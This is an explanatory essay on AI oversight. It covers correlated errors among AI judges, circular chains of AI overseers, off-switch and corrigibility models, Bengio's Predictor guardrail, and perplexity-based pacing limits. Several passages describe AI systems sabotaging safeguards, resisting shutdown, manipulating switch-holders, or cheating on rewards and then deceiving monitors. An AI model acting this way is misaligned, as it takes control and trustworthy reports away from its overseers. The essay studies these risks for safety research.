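Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently, but AI systems learn from much of the same data by similar methods, so they may fail together. This need not lower the chain's chance of success. If two steps that each succeed 76 percent of the time always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76 percent of the time instead of 57.7. But an overseer may miss exactly the mistakes that the stronger system makes, which would make each step less reliable than tests with other mistakes suggest. A later system with the same blind spot would also be unlikely to correct an earlier verdict if it re-examined it.

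Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them. For example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 percent against 41). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

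Adding more overseers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was right 72 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when independence would predict fewer than one such case. Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes:

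effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even a million judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure.

This test counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be cases of models agreeing on a defensible reading. Panels can also be useful despite the overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, estimates that 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge. Errors were less correlated between judges from different families (0.34) than between judges from the same family (0.53).

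The obvious remedy is to choose an overseer from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two overseers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

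Suppose two overseers each accept 10 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1 percent of the time. Using one method of reading models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families, which would raise that figure to 4.2 percent. The correlation across families was 0.26, which would give 3.3 percent. Keeping two overseers from the same family but halving each one's error rate would give 2.0 percent. In the experiments, pairs from different families accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, and pairs from the same family accepted 9.8 percent. With another method of reading the activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. An overseer's accuracy may therefore matter more than which family it comes from.

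### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. They asked two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do this, they share a mistake. Counting such cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. In one comparison, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and counting contradictions was enough to show that at least 11 percent were.

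The method misses any mistake that the models share and make consistently. If two models both label "61 is larger than 72" true and "61 is smaller than 72" false, each model's answers are consistent and the two models agree, so the method detects no error. Gorbett and colleagues trained a program to recognise shared errors from the models' internal activity. It did fairly well on familiar kinds of claim but much worse on new ones.

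Engineers have built reliable standards out of unreliable ones. In the nineteenth century Joseph Whitworth popularised a way to make flat metal plates without a flat plate to compare them with. Two plates can fit together perfectly if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three plates with such curves cannot all fit one another. Workers rubbed the plates together in pairs and scraped down the high spots. Three plates with the same twist could still match, so the workers also had to rotate them. The method worked because people understood geometry well enough to know which errors each comparison could miss, and nobody yet has a similar understanding of the errors that AI overseers might share.

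### Is the argument circular?

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that the chain has nothing to start from. Each system is supposed to be safe because the one that helped check it was safe, but nobody has yet built the first safe assistant. The argument is like a mathematical induction without a base case, where every step may be valid but the conclusion is still unproven.

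Anthropic has acknowledged that much depends on whether the first models to do alignment research on their own are well aligned. If they are, later work becomes much easier, but if they are not, developers may trust them foolishly and fail to notice sabotage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even a chain of honest systems could lead people to trust a dangerous one.

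In this account, Agent 0 provides the evidence that Agent 1 isn't secretly pursuing its own aims, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. The evidence must also show that Agent 1's research is reliable enough for people to use in judging Agent 2, because an honest system can be a poor judge. Much of this work has no clear standard of success. For example, somebody has to decide how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. If people systematically misjudge such questions, a system trained to win their approval will make the mistakes they are least likely to catch.

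Evidence that the next agent is safe is also hard to combine. Ten papers might each suggest that it is, but if all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they may be little stronger evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues think this problem will be worse in research done by AI agents than in research done by people, because the agents share training and may produce far more papers than anyone can check for common assumptions. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when a later result contradicts them, but here that result might come from a dangerous system already in use.

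AI already helps build the tests it has to pass. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* cites Anthropic's admission, in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, that the model had helped debug the software used to evaluate it, under time pressure. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the AI evaluators of a later model came largely from the same family, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. In both cases the results are weaker evidence than an independent check would be, though neither case shows that the model was unsafe or that the results were wrong.

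Circular checking can also do harm slowly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how one model could weaken a company's safeguards and leave gaps for its successor to exploit. This could happen without the first model intending it, because staff who rely too much on AI could let the safeguards decay. In the chain model, success at one step could then lower the chance of success at the next. Simply multiplying the chances of success at each step doesn't account for this effect.

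### Evidence from outside the chain

People can partly avoid this circularity by judging the first systems with methods that don't require trusting another AI system. A proof checker can verify an AI-written proof whether or not the AI is trustworthy, and an experiment can show whether a monitoring method catches faults that researchers planted. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI systems could do a huge amount of such experimental work, including testing and improving the oversight methods themselves. People would then use AI first on the research they can check best, and use the results to judge the rest.

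*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives some support to this approach. AI systems devised training methods that reduced alignment failures in other models, where people already knew how to measure those failures. A monitor flagged possible cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (about 2.4 percent), and none of the confirmed attempts are among the methods the study reports. But the monitor looked for cheating only after the fact and could have missed some. The study also warns about failures that nobody has a test for, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models, and these are the failures people have the least experience with.

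Errors also do not have to build up from one generation to the next. A stronger model may be better than its predecessor at finding situations in which the next model would misbehave, so developers could train against a wider range of them. Each link in the chain could then be somewhat more reliable than the last. This is not guaranteed, because the same growth in ability could help a misaligned model more than its overseer, as general ability helped evaders in the code game.

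Outside reviewers can supply some of the independence that a company's own models lack. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months. They raised concerns that DeepMind's published argument did not address, including that an AI might not need exceptional skill at hiding to cause severe harm. They cited a faulty software update in July 2024 that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody was hiding anything. Outside reviewers can question assumptions that everyone in a company shares, but they would also need help from AI once the evidence became too technical or too long for them to read.

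More than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society agreed on priorities for safety research after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They say a core gap in work on scalable oversight is that nobody has verified that the AI overseers are themselves aligned. They want researchers to measure how reliable nested oversight is and how likely several safeguards are to succeed together. They also want basic figures on how much AI research AI now does, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated work on capabilities.

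The same group warns that better oversight methods do not always improve safety, because developers could use them to build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. In the head-start example, two steps raise the chance of success from 50 to 57.7 percent when the gap is 400 points. If developers responded to that improvement by attempting a gap of 800 points with the same head start, the best chain would succeed only about 33 percent of the time.

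## Could a system be built so that people need not outthink it?

If better oversight tempts developers to build AI that is even further ahead of its overseers, people may do better with systems that don't need such clever overseers. Hinton wants to build AI that cares about people. Stuart Russell and his colleagues have looked for ways to give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Yoshua Bengio is trying to build AI that has no aims of its own. If one of these designs worked, the system could outthink people every time without harming them, but people would first need a way to find out whether it worked.

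### An AI that cares about people

Hinton presented his idea at an industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'* (Shibu, 2025) reports his warning that AI could one day control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. He therefore wanted developers to give AI something like a mother's instincts, but admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically. When he was asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really" (quoted in Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*). In August 2026, according to Egan, he still told reporters that people "have to figure out" how to do it, and thought they might manage because they were still in control.

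To copy the relationship between a mother and her baby, developers would have to shape a system's aims so that it puts people's welfare above its own survival and its current task. The system would then work out how to help people, so developers would not need to write a rule for every situation.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example that Hinton gave The Atlantic in September 2026. Someone asks an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in. Greater intelligence would help the system understand the request, but would not make it care about what people want. Swindlers, for example, often understand their victims' wishes very well. Hinton accepts this, and says that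 the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them.

Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University has built a very small version of a caring machine. In a simulated world, a neural network that plays the child can do its own task for a reward or bring water to people who ask for it. They must get the water within two steps, and if it is poisonous, the child has to replace it first. During training, another network, the mother, judges each action the child proposes and blocks the harmful ones. From these judgements, the child learns to grade every action between 0 and 1 by its effect on the other person, now and later.

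After the mother has gone, the child may choose only actions with a grade of at least 0.5, or the highest-graded ones if none reaches 0.5. Among these, it picks the one that earns it the most. Suppose the water is poisonous and two steps remain. If the child does its own task, nobody is harmed immediately, but there is no longer time both to replace the water and to serve it, so the task gets a grade of only 0.2. Replacing the water gets 1 and is the only action the child may choose.

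Balogh used a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh other forms of care. If the child multiplied each action's value by its grade, it would choose an action graded 0.2 over the best action graded 1 once it valued the first more than five times as much. With the veto, the size of the reward makes no difference. In tests after further learning, the child said nothing harmful in 270 episodes involving speech and did no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

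This world is so simple that 27 roles describe everything the child needs to know about a situation and an action. Balogh also decided in advance what counts as harm and protected the veto from change. The aim was to find out whether a less able mother could raise a more able child, but the experiments did not measure any difference in ability, so they provide little evidence about a capability gap.

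They did reveal a problem that would matter in a larger world. When the mother learned mainly from what the child was currently doing, her error on that behaviour was about one in a million, but across all possible situations and actions it was between 13 and 27 percent. Balogh found and fixed this by checking actions the child had not chosen, but nobody could list all the actions open to a superintelligence.

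### Would the care last?

A superintelligence could probably rewrite its own code, including whatever made it care about people, but Hinton told Zhao that it would not want to. He said most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off because they know this would be bad for the baby.

This is a good argument against deliberate changes, but it applies to nearly any aim. Suppose developers meant a system to care about people's welfare, and it learned to care only about their comfort. It would have the same reason to protect that mistake and resist anyone who tried to correct it. The better Hinton's argument works, the more important it is to get the system's care right the first time.

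Aims can also change without anyone choosing it. A patient person can become irritable after years of poor sleep, and further training might weaken a system's care in a similar way. A system that designed its own successor would have to solve the alignment problem for itself. Hinton seems to have become less sure that a protective drive would last. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether it could do so in systems that surpass people and change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Balogh's experiment shows that a protected veto survives further learning, but not that the child would choose to keep it, so it doesn't settle the matter.

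Rogelberg quotes Hinton as claiming, even in 2025, only that "most of them" would keep the maternal instinct. If each of a thousand systems independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing it, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 percent. Hinton would rely on the other AI mothers to restrain that system. This might work if failures were rare and independent, but a flaw in a shared training method could affect them all.

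Some critics doubt that maternal instinct exists. In *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré points to research showing that many mothers bond with their babies gradually, and argues that the idea of an innate instinct comes largely from stereotypes about women. This supports the complaint that Hinton's comparison is sexist. But it doesn't weaken his proposal much, because if mothers partly learn to care, training a machine to care is a little less strange.

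The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on hormones and other bodily processes that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, concludes that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that simulated caring would guarantee nothing once the machine's incentives changed. The lack of hormones matters less than Boran suggests, since a machine that reliably acted for people's good would keep them just as safe even if it felt nothing. The worry about incentives is more serious, because a system might act caringly only while it depended on people's approval.

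### What people would give up

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference in 2025, called Hinton's proposal "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*.

Hinton told Zhao that a much smarter system could take over if it wanted to, so people have to make it not want to. But according to Ma, he has since conceded that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often "take control away from us" to get things done. A mother also overrules a toddler who wants to run into the road, but she lets the child decide more as it grows up. People would stay in the toddler's position, so they would keep a say only if the system valued their right to decide even when they decided badly. Its designers would have to decide how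 bad a choice must be before the system steps in.

They would also have to settle whose wishes count. Hinton himself says people disagree so deeply that aligning AI with human values is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles to each other. A mother whose children are fighting has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the proposal as a simplified version of his own. He would build systems that can act only to achieve set objectives within fixed guardrails, including empathy and subservience to people. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he would add many simple rules, such as not swinging a robot arm near people, especially while it holds a kitchen knife. Such rules are easy to test, but they cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Subservience and empathy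 are meant to cover the rest, but they can conflict when people ask for something that would hurt them.

Hinton suggests that research institutes in several countries gain experience by testing, on their own country's best systems, ways of making AI not want to take over. They could share successful methods without revealing how their systems work. This would be valuable practice, but every test would involve a system that people could still overpower.

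### An AI that lets people switch it off

Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down, even when it thinks they are wrong. It differs from caring, which leads a system to do what it thinks is best for people. Corrigibility would let people fix mistakes in the system's aims, including mistakes in how it cares.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley described a simple model, the off-switch game, in which a machine has an incentive to let a person switch it off. The machine's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

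Suppose the machine is about to delete a folder of old files. There is a 60 percent chance that the files are rubbish, in which case deleting them is worth 10 to their owner. There is a 40 percent chance that they include the only copy of something important, and then deleting them is worth −20. The machine can compare its options:

- Deleting the files is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
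- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for an owner who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner will allow the deletion only if the files are rubbish.

The machine therefore does best by leaving the owner able to switch it off. It doesn't need a rule requiring obedience, because the owner's decision gives it useful information.

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the files are rubbish or not. Waiting is then worth

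0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This falls below 0, the value of switching itself off, when *e* is more than 6/14, or about 0.43. If the owner decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1.

The machine also has less reason to wait as it learns more. Using the same payoffs, the table shows how often the owner can be wrong before a machine with a given level of confidence does better without asking.

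| Machine's confidence that deleting is right | Best choice without asking | Asking pays only if the owner errs less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Switch off (worth 0) | 43% |
| 80% | Delete (4) | 33% |
| 95% | Delete (8.5) | 9.5% |
| 99% | Delete (9.7) | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | Delete (9.97) | 0.2% |

As the gap in understanding between a person and a machine widens, the person is wrong more often and the machine becomes more certain, and both give the machine less reason to defer. Yudkowsky calls the extreme case the problem of fully updated deference, in which the machine has learned all it can about what people want and so gains nothing by asking.

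If the machine's confidence is justified, this does no harm, since people are better off when it acts. The danger is misplaced confidence. Suppose the machine is 99 percent sure about the files when the true chance is 60 percent, and the owner is wrong 10 percent of the time. It will delete the files without asking, which is worth −2 on average, compared with 4.6 for asking. Ryan Carey raised this objection in 2017, when he showed that a machine with a mistaken model of what people want may ignore the off switch, which would leave them without control when they needed it.

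### Deferring to someone who knows less

However, an overseer who can recognise disasters but not good ideas can be useful to an unsure machine. If the owner always stops harmful deletions but also stops half of the harmless ones, waiting is still worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, so a machine that is only 60 percent sure should still ask.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the AI system chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can correct an action or shut the system down only if the system asks and the person is overseeing. Overman and Bayati left out any way to force a correction because they wanted to study what makes a system defer voluntarily.

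In one simulation, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its path. The simulated overseer did not know where the agent was going and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask for oversight near the lava, and the overseer learned to step in there and let the agent act alone elsewhere. The agent still completed its task and never touched the lava. In a more realistic test, two language models played the agent and the overseer in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and safety violations fell.

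Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the agent can never gain by acting more independently if that leaves the person worse off. The designers must set up the rewards to meet these conditions. That is reasonable for the paper's main concerns, such as people trusting a system too much or having too many decisions to check, but it doesn't deal with a system that already has other aims. The overseer on the grid could also recognise lava every time. An overseer in 1930 would have approved Midgley's coolant, because nobody knew then that it was harmful.

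### Making deference an aim in itself

To keep deference from weakening, Russell would make sure that a machine never becomes certain what people want. People's preferences change, and people often don't know them in advance, so a machine should always have some doubt. But a little doubt may not be enough. In the table, a machine that is 99 percent sure still acts alone if its overseer is wrong more than 2 percent of the time. Debate and other kinds of scalable oversight could lower the overseer's error rate, but the machine would still defer only while people judged well.

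Developers could instead train a system to value deference for its own sake, so that it gives way even when it expects the person to be wrong, but this is hard to specify. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI examined compensating a system for being switched off. Suppose a system expects to gain 100 units of utility by finishing its task. If it gets only 90 when somebody presses the off button, it has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If it gets 110, it has a reason to make them press it. At exactly 100 it is indifferent, but then it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors.

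In 2024 Max Harms proposed making corrigibility a system's only final aim. He argued that any other aim would sometimes conflict with deference, and that a system that aimed only to be correctable might help people find the flaws in its own training. But such a system would serve a tyrant as readily as anyone else. Anthropic took a less extreme approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It gives the model values of its own but asks it not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even where the model's ethical judgement disagrees.

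All these proposals depend on the person being free to decide. Hinton dismisses kill switches for this reason. A much smarter system could tell whoever held the switch that if they used it, the electricity would fail and people would starve, and "all it needs to be able to do is talk to us", he told Zhao. A system that sought permission could technically meet its aim by persuading people to give permission. Designers would therefore have to define deference so that it excludes manipulation, but nobody has precisely defined the difference between manipulating people and giving them good advice they didn't expect.

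Experiments can show whether current models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research found that some language models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a task. Developers can train models not to do this and test them again. They can also get a value for *e* by measuring how often overseers are wrong on questions with known answers. With a superintelligence, they would need to know *e* for decisions that no human can check, and whether the system would still defer once it had the power to refuse.

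### An AI with no aims of its own

A system with no goals would have no reason to resist shutdown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely claims are to be true, without pursuing any goal in the world.

Developers first train today's language models to imitate human writing, then reward them for replies that people like. Bengio thinks both kinds of training can give a model goals that nobody intended, because people's writing reflects their drives and a model can win approval by flattery. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to train the Predictor, the core of Scientist AI.

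Software would first separate what people have said from what is true. If a contractor wrote that a bridge is safe, the software would record only that the contractor made this claim on a certain date. The Predictor would then assign a probability to the bridge being safe. Its estimate might allow for the possibility that a contractor who has skipped inspections would write the same thing about a weak bridge. A system that had only learned to imitate contractors would repeat that the bridge is safe.

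The Predictor's training must also never depend on the effects of its answers. Suppose a forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers rewarded the forecaster for being right, it could learn to bring about the events it predicts. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, so its training would not reward it for causing a bank run. People could also ask it what would happen if its answer had no influence.

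A Predictor could serve as a guardrail that protects people from other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent may proceed, the guardrail estimates the likely benefits and harms and compares them with limits that people have set.

The design by Bengio and colleagues limits how much an action can raise the odds of harm compared with doing nothing. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 0.1 percent without the patch and 0.5 percent with it. The patch raises the odds about fivefold, so a guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block it. But if the patch closes a security hole that would otherwise cause a failure 2 percent of the time, installing it lowers the odds, and the guardrail allows it.

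The overseer no longer has to outthink the agent, because the Predictor does. People only have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. They would trust the Predictor because of how they had trained it, rather than relying on an earlier AI system to justify that trust, as they would in a chain of AI overseers.

### Could a system without aims be useful, and stay that way?

People might get less from a system that only informs them, as Conitzer's ants did when the fungus came. Bengio and colleagues reply that much of science consists of explaining data and choosing good experiments, which does not require a system with goals. Probabilities are enough to identify which of a hundred candidate drugs is most likely to work and which test would reduce the uncertainty most. For tasks that need action, ordinary software could question the Predictor and act on its answers.

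That software would bring back some of the danger. A program that repeatedly queried the Predictor for the action that would most increase a company's profits, and then took that action, would be an agent even if the Predictor had no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent people from using the Predictor in this way. They want the goal-seeking part to be code that people can read and check, with the guardrail approving each action. This seems a real improvement on goals hidden in a neural network, but it protects people only if users leave the guardrail on.

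Critics also ask whether the Predictor might develop goals of its own that nobody notices. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, a Predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many related questions while staying accurate enough elsewhere to do well in training. They argue that very few possible Predictors would do this, and that nothing in the training would favour those few. They prove that if this is right, and the training meets certain other conditions, it is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

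The argument depends mostly on its conditions, above all on whether training could produce a hidden goal. A hundred errors would hardly ever occur together by accident, but a single hidden goal could produce all of them at once. Bengio's strongest point is that more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to the one correct set of probabilities, making it both more accurate and safer. In agents, he and his colleagues expect more computing power to make hidden goals more likely. If they are right, people would have less to fear from a wider capability gap as long as the more capable system was a Predictor.

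An honest Predictor can still be wrong. The proof concerns the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the available data. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest mistakes that more data would have prevented. The guardrail therefore cannot fully make up for the lack of experience.

People can test the guardrail's forecasts of common events. They would need about 30,000 independent forecasts without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule, to be confident that harms it puts at one in 10,000 are no more frequent than that. They can't collect that many for a disaster that could happen only once, so they would have to assume that the guardrail's accuracy on common events carries over to rare ones. It therefore seems wise to combine the guardrail with other, partly independent controls, as *AI Safety* recommends.

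### What exists so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. He started with $40 million from philanthropists. According to LawZero (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing power in July 2026 for training and testing the core components. LawZero also announced that Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars in September.

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI's first job will be to guard systems such as Claude and Gemini. The 2026 safety argument specifies what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. Separating the two may be difficult because a measuring instrument's error would enter the data as a fact, and much of what people know comes from reports they cannot independently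 check.

Meanwhile, companies are selling agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that this was likely, because a system that can act will usually be more profitable than one that only advises, and can learn faster by choosing what to look at. Bengio and his colleagues anticipated the pressure to build agents, and designed the guardrail partly for a world where people build them despite the risks.

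A guardrail also takes up its users' time. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten would do serious harm. If the guardrail catches 99 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others, it will stop nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff who review the blocked actions will find about one harmful action in every thousand. They will be tempted to loosen the guardrail, especially if a competitor has none and nothing has yet gone wrong there.

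## Would limits on capability and pace let people gain the experience they lack?

A company would have less reason to loosen its guardrail if its competitors had to keep to the same limits. In autumn 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed limits for the whole industry. Their plans differ, but both aim to keep the steps in capability small enough, or far enough apart in time, for people to learn from one system before a stronger one exists.

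Suppose researchers need six months to find a new system's main faults, and a stronger system appears every six months. They would finish studying each system just as the next one arrived. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If new systems came every three months, two stronger ones would have appeared by the time the researchers understood the first. People could catch up by spacing the systems out, or by making each one similar enough to the last to need less study.

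Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause, a temporary halt to progress, from pacing, which is choosing how fast to go and slowing down when institutions cannot keep up. He expects governments to attempt pacing before long, but complains that nobody knows what it would involve. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress in safety methods and the ability to judge risk. Restraint gives people time, which makes AI safer only if they use it for the other two.

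### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want the leading developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

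Altman and Brockman call for shared limits on superintelligence because, even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The same objection applies to Hinton's idea of an AI mother, which might look after people very well but leave them no say. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up that say.

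This rule would restrict how far a system's abilities may exceed people's, whereas most safety rules restrict what a system may do. If experts could still follow a system's work with some effort, they could judge much of it directly, and premise 3 of the opening argument would lose most of its force. But the gap differs from task to task. AI systems are already far ahead of nearly everyone at proving theorems, so a single limit would have to ignore some abilities or average over them.

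Altman and Brockman give no numbers. They also don't say who would decide whether a company's safeguards are sufficient, or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but companies that can loosen their own limits are bound only by the conditions they set for doing so.

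### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been more specific a few days earlier. He proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next word. If it gave the *n* words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

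A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gives half the correct words a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because 1/2 × 1/8 is 1/16, the same as 1/4 × 1/4. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 1. No model can score 1 on real text, because some words are unpredictable, such as the one that follows "she rolled the dice and got a".

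Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.90, or a perplexity of about 2.5. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the figure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2. That would mean going from giving the correct word a probability of about 40 percent to giving it about 50 percent. (Both figures are geometric averages.)

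He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the programs that now look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. That example is sensible because the UK AI Security Institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down.

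Perplexity has some advantages over other measures. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many tests of AI became obsolete. A limit on computing power would miss improvements in efficiency, which account for much of the recent acceleration according to a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Perplexity also reflects progress whether people or AI systems made it.

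But people can't tell from the number what a model can do. Yudkowsky responded, in a reply Mowshowitz also quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki himself says he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68, and that developers may not be testing for it. People would therefore have to choose the limit without the experience they need to know where it belongs.

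### What a limit on perplexity would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for good results and it learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

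Sina Finance's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives figures from Kaplan's reply that show how large the omission is. The capability score is an index Anthropic calculates from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

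A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz draws the same lesson from OpenAI's data, in which GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so a limit would now restrain more.

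Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. That could make oversight harder, because a model that learns from rewards may learn to get them by cheating. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

Companies could also manipulate the perplexity measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

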